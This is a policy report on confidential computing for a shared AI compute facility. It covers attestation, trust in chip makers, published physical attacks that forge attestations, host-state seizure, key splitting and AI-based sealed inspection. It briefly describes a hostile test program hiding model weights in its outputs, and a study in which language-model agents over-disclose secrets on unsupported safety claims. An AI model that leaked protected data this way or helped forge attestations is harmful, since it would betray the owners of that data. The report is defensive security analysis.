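Confidential computing is well established on ordinary processors. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists products from Intel, AMD, IBM and Arm, and services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Support on AI chips is newer, but it now extends to jobs that use several chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that it does not, repeating an outdated claim from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues.

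*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes protection for up to eight chips in one server. On the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, all eight chips can join a single confidential virtual machine, but the links between them are unencrypted, so someone who tapped the links could read the data crossing them. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links as well. Both generations need an Intel processor with the TDX feature or an AMD processor with SEV. Eight-chip protection has also worked in practice. Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight protected Blackwell chips, and Verma and Drean did so on eight chips of each generation.

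NVIDIA advertises that in Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, a single protected domain covers a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 processors. The company gives no measurements, so this claim is much weaker evidence than the tests on eight chips.

A job can still run across more than one server or rack if each machine attests separately and the program encrypts the traffic between them, but it loses the fast route, in which a network card normally reads an AI chip's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this direct access, so data has to go from the AI chip to the processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the other AI chip. They didn't measure how much time this adds. A newer standard, TDISP, would bring the network card inside the protected environment, but the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system they tested.

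These limits largely explain why the *AViD Workshop 2026* report judged present systems typically unsuited to training or running the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. Eight B200 chips, the kind Asad and Grunseid tested, have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. A rack of 72 chips with the same memory per chip would have about 13 terabytes, so Rubin may well remove the obstacle to running such models. Training them takes thousands of chips, however, and no public measurement shows confidential computing working well at that scale.

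The hospitals' job is between these extremes. Its 64 chips would fit in one Rubin rack or fill eight Blackwell servers, with eight sets of attestation reports and an unknown slowdown for the traffic between servers. The consortium could instead use a single eight-chip server and wait about 16 days rather than two, not counting any slowdown from the protection. Those times assume H100s, so the wait would be shorter on Blackwell chips, which are faster.

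### How much slower does it get?

The protection adds almost nothing to the calculations themselves, because they use readable data inside the chip. The delay comes from data and commands crossing the encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid timed one command from the processor to an AI chip at 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. When they ran a nine-billion-parameter model with widely used software, each step of text generation took about 185 such commands:

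185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection, and protection made it about 50% longer. Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a test program that imitated text generation, this cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

The table gives the extra time that larger models needed for the same work. The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid, the 397-billion-parameter figure from NVIDIA, and the fine-tuning figures from Verma and Drean. The last two sources report lost speed, which has to be converted to extra time. A machine that keeps 79% of its speed needs 1/0.79, or 1.27, times as long.

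| Work | Hardware | Model size (parameters) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model | Four B200 chips | 229 billion | 1.5% |
| Running a model | Eight B200 chips | 229 billion | About 3% |
| Running a model | B300 server | 397 billion | 1–8% |
| Training | Eight B200 chips | 41 billion | 13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |
| Full fine-tuning | Eight H200 chips | 31 billion | 22% |
| Full fine-tuning | Eight B300 chips | 70 billion | 27% |
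| Training an add-on | Eight H200 chips | 31 billion | 48% |
| Training an add-on | Eight B300 chips | 70 billion | 42% |

The low figures for running a model depend on software adapted to confidential mode. With unadapted software, Asad and Grunseid measured a 34–39% loss of speed for an eight-billion-parameter model on one B200. Verma and Drean saw the delay between tokens more than double when an unadapted program served few users at once. The loss also depends on the length of the answers. On eight B200s, the 229-billion-parameter model lost about 14% of its speed when it gave short answers and about 1% when its answers were eight times as long.

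Training slows down more because the chips constantly exchange partial results. Verma and Drean found that each exchange takes about 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell, however small the message. Training an add-on requires less calculation per step but many of the same exchanges and commands, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

All of these testers have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which uses it to run models for customers, and NVIDIA sells the chips. That is a reason to doubt the low figures, although Tinfoil published the highest performance losses in training of the three. Verma and Drean also measured each training set-up only once per mode, so a gap of a few points between rows is weak evidence of a real difference.

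Even the results in the worst rows are far better than older ones. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that protected training on four chips took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for one version of GPT-2, an early language model. Each chip had to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate many small messages. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2 slowdown to about three times. A facility's planners shouldn't use these figures for Blackwell chips, but the figures show how much a badly chosen setting can slow training.

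The 70-billion-parameter model in the test is the same size as the hospitals' model. If the same 27% slowdown applied to their full fine-tuning, the estimated 46 hours would become about 58, and the $7,700 bill for the chips would rise by about $2,000, a modest price for keeping the staff away from the patient records. The slowdown would also use up nearly all of the 30% margin that a facility might allow when it compares declared and actual compute, so the facility would have to measure the slowdown of each approved program and adjust its estimate.

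### The reviewer is locked out too

If the consortium replaced its clinical notes with pathogen data, the same program would load on the same chips and the attestation would be just as valid. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that attestation establishes which software is running but not whether that software follows a policy. The measurement only identifies the program. It is useful to a reviewer if someone trustworthy has already examined and approved that exact program.

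Confidential computing therefore moves the review earlier. The facility would keep a list of approved measurements and give chips only to programs that match one, so the reviewer would know that no one had swapped the program after approval. The applicant would check the same measurement before releasing its keys, to confirm that the staff had not added code to copy the weights.

This works best when the program is not secret. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program is a generic loader whose source code all parties can audit, and the secrets are in the files it decrypts. Each party can check that the audited source produced the running program by building it independently and comparing the results. The British centre at Banbury struggled to do this with Huawei's products. The hospitals' standard fine-tuning program should be much easier to check this way, and reviewers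 would have to approve it only once for all its users.

An applicant with an unpublished training method has a harder choice. If the method is part of the measured program, whoever approves the program has to read it. If the method arrives later in an encrypted file, nobody at the facility reads it, but the measurement then covers only a loader that would run any file it was given. The loader could add a fingerprint of the decrypted file to its report. That would pin down which method ran, but the reviewer would still need someone to say what the method does. (Software inside the protected environment might be able to inspect it instead.)

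Even an approved program can behave differently if the measurement leaves something out. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this weakness in an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, which Gloria Z cites. If the hospitals' program accepted the name of an extra code folder as an unmeasured start-up option, an applicant could get the standard program approved and then point it at a different folder.

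The list of approved programs also needs constant maintenance. When engineers find a security hole in an approved program, the facility and the key owners have to withdraw approval from that version immediately. Otherwise an attacker could start it on genuine hardware, obtain the keys with a valid attestation, and use the hole to read the files. The facility and the key owners should also reject any chip that reports that it is in NVIDIA's developer mode, which keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on.

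A facility that cannot read a workload can still use its meters and current sensors. Its traffic limits also still work, because encryption barely changes the size of a file. For the hospitals, an approved program would confirm that the job trains a model and which model it starts from, and it could run the agreed tests at the end and release only the scores. The reviewer would have to take the consortium's word for the job's purpose and the content of the records, as with a written summary.

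Gloria Z also describes a gap that matters more at a firm's own data centre, where the operator can show an inspector one attested virtual machine and secretly run another on different chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a hidden 1% of a 10,000-chip centre would do about 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. A shared facility assigns the chips itself, and in the set-ups that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, each AI chip belongs entirely to one virtual machine. An applicant therefore has no spare chips for a second job unless the facility's staff help.

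### Trusting the company that made the chip

With confidential computing, applicants need to trust the facility's staff less but the chip makers more. The certificates behind every attestation lead back to NVIDIA and to Intel or AMD. Anyone who controls a maker's certifying key could, in principle, certify a false key and use it to sign a report with any measurement, without owning a real chip. The signature would be valid and the measurement would match an approved program, so the applicant's key server would send the attacker the decryption key.

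Applicants must trust the makers of both the main processor and the AI chip, because both chips handle readable data and a single dishonest or hacked maker is enough to make theft possible. With a forged processor report, a thief could pose as the whole virtual machine. With a forged AI chip report, a thief could attach a fake chip to a genuine virtual machine and receive the weights.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all headquartered in Santa Clara, California. An applicant from a country that distrusts the United States might reasonably doubt that any of them would refuse a secret order from the US government. There is no public evidence that any of them has forged an attestation, but an applicant might not be able to detect a well-made forgery.

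Outsiders can't inspect the design well enough to settle whether it has a hidden weakness. Verma and Drean, whose business runs on NVIDIA's chips, found that commands on Blackwell became about twice as slow when they used several chips instead of one. They called the cause a mystery that NVIDIA would have to explain. Specialists who can't find the cause of a delay they can measure are unlikely to find a weakness that the designer deliberately hid.

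As a precaution, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when an approved job needs it, and logging every key release. The developer could switch its server on for only the few minutes when the hospitals' job starts, which would leave a thief with a forged report very little time to use it. Open designs for the security parts of a chip, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, let outsiders study the plans but don't let them confirm that a factory followed them. Under an agreement, inspectors could watch the chip makers create and store their keys, but applicants would then have to trust the inspectors.

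A thief may not need the chip maker's help if they can extract the signing key from a chip. Pogorelec notes that a signature made with an extracted key looks the same as a genuine one, and NVIDIA's design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks by whoever holds the machine.

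## What protects an applicant from the state that hosts the facility?

No other adversary has all of the host state's options for getting the hospitals' patient records. The state can order the facility's guards to open the door, have a court demand the files, or open crates of new servers at customs. It also has leverage over the staff and the power supply.

The danger grows if the host state also has power over the chip makers. A forged attestation would get a thief the decryption key, but the thief would still need the encrypted files, which the host state already has. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that a government with power over both the operator and the chip maker would defeat confidential computing completely. The engineer admits that the part about getting keys from chip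 makers is speculative. Still, all three chip makers are American, so the risk is a reason to build the facility outside the United States.

### Cheap attacks on protected memory

Since late 2024, researchers have published five attacks that defeat confidential computing on Intel or AMD main processors by tampering with a server's memory. The costs in the table come from SecurityWeek for the first two attacks and from the Ritual engineer for WireTap. The costs for the other two are the researchers' own figures, from Chuang, Seto and colleagues' *TEE.fail* (2026) and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* (2026). SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is the generation before it.

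| Attack | Published | Equipment | Products affected | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Protected memory |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Protected memory, which the attacker could also alter |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | A key for signing false attestations |
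| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel's signing keys, and a secret key inside an AMD-protected machine |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, a victim's memory and the means to forge attestations |

An attacker generally needs physical access to the server once, and control of its ordinary software, which the facility's administrators have. DDRop requires only minutes of physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering in transit and government compulsion as ways to get that access, and a host state could use any of them.

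An applicant should worry more about forged attestations than about a brief look at memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel processor with a fully trusted, up-to-date status and used it to sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's check with a report from an AI chip in a different computer, while their own job ran without any protection. If the host state deceived the hospitals this way, it would get both keys and could decrypt all the weights and records whenever it chose. DDRop can forge reports even under TDX's stricter optional setting, although The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the team read a victim's memory only under the default setting.

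These demonstrations worked on hardware that companies sell today, so they are strong evidence that the attacks are possible. There seems to be no public case of a government using such an attack.

AMD and Intel never promised to stop somebody who can open the machine. AMD fixed BadRAM with a firmware update, but Battering RAM got around the update, according to The Hacker News (2025). Both companies have since declined to fix the other physical attacks published in 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another report, from De Meulemeester and others, and cites the product's technical paper, which already excluded the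 attack.

Chipmakers may also be unable to repair the chips they have already sold. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors with an update. When the makers moved that encryption from PCs to servers, they weakened it so that it could cover a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. On 12 November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips (TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reprints the press release), but those go into specialised equipment and don't replace server processors.

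*TEE Anchor* (2026) reasonably argues that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better. This security helps against outside intruders, but it does much less to protect an applicant from the government that controls the guards.

Some attacks use only software and need no physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) shows that a hostile operator can read and change memory protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* describes another leak from AMD-protected machines to the operator's software, and AMD has given the flaw an official vulnerability number. Updates can usually fix software flaws, so an applicant's key server should refuse to send keys to any machine that lacks the latest updates.

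### Guards, seals and random checks

Applicants can at least insist that an attestation comes from a chip inside the building. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from a list of processors known to be in secure places. Otherwise, the host state could buy one Intel server, extract its key in a government laboratory and use it against every applicant. If applicants use a list, the state has to tamper with one of the facility's own machines, where other people may notice. Intel has published a standard way for operators to sign for the processors in their custody, though the tools for it had not shipped when the Ritual engineer wrote.

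The Ritual engineer calls this kind of attack "loud", meaning likely to be noticed, because somebody has to bring in equipment, install it on a live machine and retrieve the data, and several people will know. But a host state could use its own officers for every step unless the facility's members insist on having their people there too.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft by Cankaya, describes physical measures for a data centre that one state owns and a rival checks. The measures also suit a shared facility whose members distrust the host. Cameras, sensors or guards would record who enters and which devices they touch. Inspectors would open random machines and take some parts to a laboratory, so these parts should be easy to swap. Tamper-evident seals would help, but Cankaya does not rely on them alone. Inspectors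 and guards would come from different backgrounds and watch one another. Guards from several states could not hold off the host's army, so their job would be to raise the alarm and tell their own governments.

A made-up case gives a sense of the odds. A facility with 10,000 chips has 1,250 eight-chip servers. Suppose that the host state has secretly tampered with 12 of them and that inspectors open 50 at random. The chance that they open at least one of the 12 is about

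1 − (1 − 50/1250)¹² ≈ 39%

The facility could also draw the hospitals' eight servers by lot just before the job starts. The chance that the draw includes a tampered server is then about

1 − (1 − 12/1250)⁸ ≈ 7%

The draw helps only if the key servers reject reports from all but the eight servers drawn and the host state cannot rig the draw. The first figure also assumes that inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. Tampering may be getting harder to recognise, because earlier devices for DDR5 were bulky and slowed the memory down, while DDRop's small board runs at full speed.

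Cankaya uses a simple condition for when a state that wants to stay undetected will refrain from cheating:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If the chance of discovery is 39%, the host state should refrain from stealing when its losses from discovery would exceed about 2.6 times what it hopes to gain. The prospect of losing the facility and its members' trust might be enough to deter it from stealing clinical notes, but might not be enough to protect the weights of a leading model.

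Cankaya thinks complete protection against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely soon, if ever. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report likewise aims for enclosures that at least detect and record an attack if they can't prevent it.

### Why rivals can't share one trusted chip

The cameras, alarms and key-release devices contain chips too, and each state will suspect the ones that another state supplied. Cankaya argues that rival states can't solve this with a single chip that everybody inspects and then trusts. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon, without adding circuits or changing the layout, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal this. Close examination also tends to destroy a chip, so the inspectors install a different chip from the one they examined. Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics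 for three decades and, by Cankaya's account, have failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

Cankaya proposes instead that each side bring its own device and compare the results. On the facility's outgoing link, for example, a splitter made of fused glass fibres, simple enough to check with a microscope, gives both devices a copy of the same data. Each device works out what should leave the building, and the message goes out only if the results match, so if one state's device adds anything extra, the other state's device blocks it. The sides also resend each message through their own equipment to remove signals hidden in its timing or in the light itself.

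A dishonest device can still leak one bit at a time by failing on purpose, because each failure is a signal. The states therefore have to agree on how many failures they will tolerate. At ten failures a year, a three-kilobyte, one-page description of a training method would take 2,400 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 26.

Nobody seems to have built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly to invite corrections. The Ritual engineer points out that adding machines makes a result more trustworthy, since one honest machine is enough to reveal an error, but every added machine that holds a secret is another place to steal it from. Paired devices therefore suit tasks such as releasing keys, raising alarms and controlling outgoing traffic. They can't replace the training chips, which would still handle the hospitals' records in readable form.

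### Splitting a key among states

A secret becomes safer in several hands if no single hand holds all of it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose that the key is the number 7 and that any two of three states should be able to recover it. Someone draws a straight line that starts at height 7, say

y = 7 + 5x

and gives each state one point on it: (1, 12), (2, 17) or (3, 22). Any two points fix the line and so reveal the 7. A single point fits a line from any starting height, so one state alone learns nothing. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, and they replace the line with a curve if more than two states have to cooperate.

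ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, already uses this method. It has split the means of recovering the system's master signing key among seven volunteers from different countries, and recovery requires five of them.

If a compute facility required three of five shares for access, a host state with one share would need help from two other governments. But any three members could block access by refusing. A higher threshold would make theft harder, but fewer members would then be needed to block access.

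Applicants don't need to split keys among states to protect their own files, because they can keep those keys at home. Splitting is more useful for records that the facility has to read later, such as applications and reviewers' notes. When the states put the key together, whoever controls the machine they use can copy it. Cryptographers have methods for computing on shares without joining them, but the Ritual engineer warns that these methods are slower and add network traffic.

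### What the host state can promise

Treaties already put some buildings off limits to the police. Under the 1957 headquarters agreement between Austria and the IAEA, Austrian officials may not enter the agency's Vienna headquarters on duty without the Director General's consent. Austria must also give the agency's need for services such as electricity the same priority as the needs of its own essential government bodies. The agency's archives are inviolable, including documents it holds but does not own. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Swiss–French border, has comparable agreements with both of its hosts. In general, national courts cannot try the staff of either organisation for their official acts unless the organisation waives their immunity.

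Almost everything valuable at a compute facility would belong to applicants, so the facility's agreement with the host state would need the same protection for files that the facility holds but does not own. The agreement should also name encrypted drives, keys and the contents of working memory, which no one had in mind in 1957.

Immunity for a building does not necessarily cover the companies that work in it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with a valid order, demand data in a cloud provider's "possession, custody, or control" even when the data is abroad. If a provider under US jurisdiction ran the facility's machines, it could receive such an order, and the facility might have to defend its immunity in an American court. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) describes a buyer's guide that graded seven large cloud providers and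 found that none had an answer to the act. The guide's lead analyst, Amit Eyal Govrin, adds that a provider may call on an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad to deal with a fault in a German data centre.

The guide comes from a sister company of the website that reported it, but Microsoft has conceded much the same point. In June 2025 the legal director of its French subsidiary told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. He also said no such transfer had ever happened.

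Some government demands for data are secret. National security letters usually forbid the recipient to tell the customer, and the Ritual engineer says that the US government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters cover records about customers, such as who they are and when they connected, but not the contents of their files. The engineer's post therefore overstates their reach when it suggests that one would probably get the government everything. Orders under US foreign intelligence law can reach the contents, and they can also be secret.

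The CLOUD Act creates no duty to decrypt, so a provider that has never held the keys can hand over only encrypted files. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, has argued that the purpose of confidential computing is to make compelled disclosure too technically difficult. Glaze also thinks that a cloud company would not order staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy its business. That may well be true of a company, but a host state can jail a whistleblower and has less to lose if the theft is exposed.

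Immunity has a fairly good record against police raids. No Austrian raid on the IAEA seems to be publicly known, nor any Swiss or French raid on CERN's archives. But when a state does violate immunity, the legal response can be slow. In 2016 Slovenian police seized documents at the country's central bank, including some that belonged to the archives of the European Central Bank. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that Slovenia had violated those archives, but only in December 2020, after the police had held the documents for more than four years.

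Immunity has done much less to stop spying. In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, from leaked documents, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into the video-conferencing system of the United Nations in New York, where the United States is the host state. The magazine also listed the IAEA as an NSA target. Immunity also gives little protection where those in power ignore it. In October 2025 the Houthi movement, which controls Yemen's capital, raided a UN compound there and took phones, computers and servers, according to a UN official.

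An immune facility would also be hard to sue. If its staff leaked a patient's records, the patient probably could not sue the facility in the host state's courts. The founding treaty would have to provide another tribunal for patients and for applicants whose methods were stolen.

### If the host state seizes the site

Suppose troops enter the building on the second morning of the hospitals' job. The facility's drives hold the model, the records and the latest saved copy of the new weights, all encrypted. The developer and the consortium keep the keys on their own servers in other countries. If the troops take the drives, they can't read what is on them as long as the encryption holds.

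Data in use needs separate protection, because working copies of the keys, the weights and some of the records are in the machines' memory. An alarm would have to erase them before anyone could reach them. Small devices can already do this for keys. The highest level of FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, requires a device to detect penetration of its casing from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected keys. A rack of AI chips is much harder to enclose, because it can draw over 100 kilowatts and needs openings for cables and coolant. No one seems to have publicly tested an alarm that erases a whole rack under attack.

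False alarms would be affordable for a job of this size. If the program saves an encrypted copy every two hours, the hospitals lose at most 128 chip-hours per alarm, which cost $320 at $2.50 per chip-hour. The facility could therefore make the alarm very sensitive. Losing two hours of a training run on 10,000 chips would cost $50,000.

The consortium can also limit what a raid would expose if the alarm failed. Its records are about 25 million notes of 300 words each. It could shuffle them, encrypt them in 48 batches, and have its key server release one key an hour. If the program erases each batch after use, raiders could read roughly 520,000 notes instead of 25 million. This doesn't protect the developer's weights, which stay in memory for the whole job.

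A hidden device is worse than a raid because it sets off no alarm and can copy one batch after another. If it can read all eight servers, it will have copied all 25 million notes by the end of the second day. The consortium should therefore remove names and addresses before the records leave the hospitals. It should probably also leave out patients with very rare diseases, because a determined reader could identify them without a name.

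## Can software inspect the code and report only a verdict?

Confidential computing can prove which file ran, but if a training method or a dataset arrives encrypted, nobody at the facility knows what the file contains. Sealed inspection is meant to solve this problem. The applicant and the reviewer agree on an inspection program and on the few answers it may give. The program runs beside the applicant's files in a protected environment, reads them in full and sends out one of the agreed answers. The environment then erases its copies. If everything works, the reviewer learns only the answer.

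The inspector may be an ordinary program that counts, searches or compares. For questions that need judgement, it can be an AI model. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted third party that two sides usually lack when they distrust each other. The sides agree on the model, the prompt (its written instructions), and which inputs and outputs are allowed. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords without encryption. The model reads the business's code and database, and can output only "YES" or "NO".

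Shumailov and colleagues also suggest that a public model could check the secret parts of a program during attestation. That would suit an applicant with an unpublished method, but they call the result only a "soft guarantee". Nobody can prove that a language model has understood what it read, in the way that cryptographers can prove properties of their protocols. The model must also keep nothing from one inspection to the next, or one applicant's secrets could influence the answer about another's files.

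*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a system built at Nokia Bell Labs that issues a signed certificate after such an inspection. The inspection program is public, while the inspected data, model or software stays confidential. Anyone can check the certificate later, so the hospitals could have their records inspected once and show the result to several facilities. But the design assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware or measures its side channels. An applicant that inspected its own files on its own servers could do both, so the facility should accept certificates only from machines that it or a neutral party guards.

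### Inspecting the hospitals' job

The consortium's package contains the fine-tuning program, its settings, the developer's model and 25 million clinical notes. Suppose the two sides agree on four questions.

| Question | Inspector | What could make the answer "unclear" |
|---|---|---|
| Do the files match the declared fingerprints? | Ordinary program | Nothing |
| Do the notes contain about ten billion tokens? | Ordinary program | Damaged or unreadable files |
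| Does the program only fine-tune the declared model and save the result? | AI model with code-analysis tools | Code that writes further code while it runs |
| Are the notes really clinical notes? | AI model | Laboratory reports with long DNA sequences |

Software can read all the notes. At two operations per weight per token, an inspector with 8 billion parameters needs

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ = 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

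The job's own 64 chips could do that in about an hour and three quarters for about $280. An inspector with 70 billion parameters would probably judge better but take 15 hours and cost about $2,400. Both are cheaper than human reviewers, who would cost an estimated $8,000 and could read only 500 of the notes.

Both sides read the inspection program beforehand, and the consortium's key server releases the keys only to that program. If all four answers are favourable, the environment outputs "pass" and the fingerprint of the inspected package. The facility starts a job only if its fingerprint matches that one.

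Suppose the inspector finds 4,000 laboratory reports containing bacterial DNA and can't tell whether they belong to patients. The reviewer should receive only the word "unclear", but the consortium needs to know more. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a design in which the inspector writes a full account of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the owner of the files can open it. The consortium could then delete the reports and resubmit, or let one reviewer read them with the names removed. If it did neither by an agreed date, the facility would refuse the job.

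The parties have to agree on this procedure before anyone runs the inspector. If "unclear" counted as a pass, dishonest applicants would write code that nobody can follow. If it counted as a final refusal, honest applicants with unusual code would lose access. A dishonest applicant also learns from the private account what the inspector noticed, so the facility would have to limit attempts, perhaps to three.

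### What the OpenMined pilot tested

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried part of this arrangement with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which probably took place in late 2024. The pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation using one's secret model and the other's secret test questions, then run it without either seeing the other's files.

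Each side first provided a mock version of its files, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used these mock files to write the test program, then submitted it with rules on its inputs, its outputs and when it could run. Staff on both sides read the program and the rules and signed their approval, without seeing the real model or questions. The real files were then sent over an encrypted connection to a protected NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The program ran, the researcher received the results, and the environment shut down.

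The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call together. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so reaching agreement, the part Trask and colleagues had set out to measure. For a facility with 28,500 small jobs a year, 28 minutes per job would come to about 13,300 hours for each participant, or eight full-time staff. The facility could avoid most of this by approving one standard inspection program for many applicants.

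In the pilot, the small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's tests. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a real developer would want to hide. The pilot used one chip, and Trask and colleagues note that a cluster could leak secrets through the timing of messages between chips. They report no attempts to cheat. A hostile researcher could, for instance, have written a test program that hid pieces of the model in its results, and the only defence was human review of the program.

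The pilot is therefore good evidence that two organisations can complete the paperwork, but it provides very little evidence about security. It also tested a finished model, whereas the reviewer of the hospitals' job must first assess code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar arrangement for states that want to test each other's models, but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

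### AI agents that negotiate over a secret

Inventors have long faced a similar problem. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but after seeing it may have no reason to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting two AI agents, one for each side, in a protected environment. The inventor's agent reveals everything, the investor's agent judges it, and they bargain. If they agree, the environment releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes the whole conversation, whereas a human reader couldn't be made to forget the invention.

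They also calculate how valuable a secret this can protect. Suppose that the secret is split among several hardware providers, that *k* of them must collude to steal it, that each break-in has a chance *p* of being noticed, and that a provider pays a penalty *C* if the theft comes to light. The colluders all escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k* and then share the proceeds, so theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

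*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a $10 million penalty and a 50% chance of detection, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $10 million. If three must collude, the limit rises to $210 million. A leading developer's training method could be worth far more than that. The formula also assumes that the providers are independent, but a host state that can pressure all three makes them in effect a single provider. The penalty may also matter little to a state.

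Stephenson and colleagues allow for agents' mistakes by giving the buyer's agent a spending limit and letting the seller's agent refuse a low offer, which caps the loss on both sides. A reviewer's mistakes have no equivalent cap, because the harm from wrongly approving a dangerous job doesn't depend on a budget.

Agents also have trouble judging whether their environment is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, put ten language models in the inventor's role for 2,000 runs and had another model score, from 0 to 1, how much each one disclosed. None of the runs used a real protected environment, so the experiment tested only how the models reacted to evidence about one.

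| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| Not protected | 0.303 |
| Protected, according to the prompt | 0.445 |
| Protected, and the security check passed | 0.468 |
| Protected according to the prompt, but the check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. After a passed check, seven disclosed more than they had when the prompt made only an unsupported claim, and three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure fell by about 71%. On average, the unsupported claim raised disclosure far more than the passed check then added. A facility shouldn't let a model decide whether to disclose. An ordinary key server can check the attestation and withhold the files until it is valid, as in the hospitals' case.

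### How SecureDNA screens orders

The nearest working example is SecureDNA, a free service that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order want to refuse dangerous sequences, but their customers' orders may be trade secrets. The list of dangerous sequences is also sensitive, because someone who knew exactly what was on it could try to evade the screening. SecureDNA hides both the orders and the list. It has operated since late 2022, according to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025).

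*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. The DNA maker's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and compares a fingerprint of each piece with the fingerprints on the list. An ordinary fingerprint would not protect such short pieces, because a snooper could fingerprint every possible piece and look for matches. The fingerprint therefore also depends on a secret key that the DNA maker never sees. In simplified form, the DNA maker's computer turns a piece into a number *x*, raises it to a random power *b*, and sends *x^b* to a key server. The server raises that to its own secret power *k* and returns *x^(bk)*. The DNA maker's computer then removes *b* to get *x^k*, the fingerprint. This exchange reveals nothing about *x* to the server or about *k* to the DNA maker. SecureDNA splits the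 key among several servers, so no single server can apply it alone.

The database holds only fingerprints. It returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated record that the screening took place. Baum and colleagues tried the system on 67 million base pairs (letters of DNA) that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made, and it denied 0.41% of the genes. They checked the flagged orders by hand and found no random false alarms, since every denied gene was closely related to a listed hazard. Screening an order of typical length took less time than most web pages take to load. The trial measured false alarms but not how many hazards get past the system.

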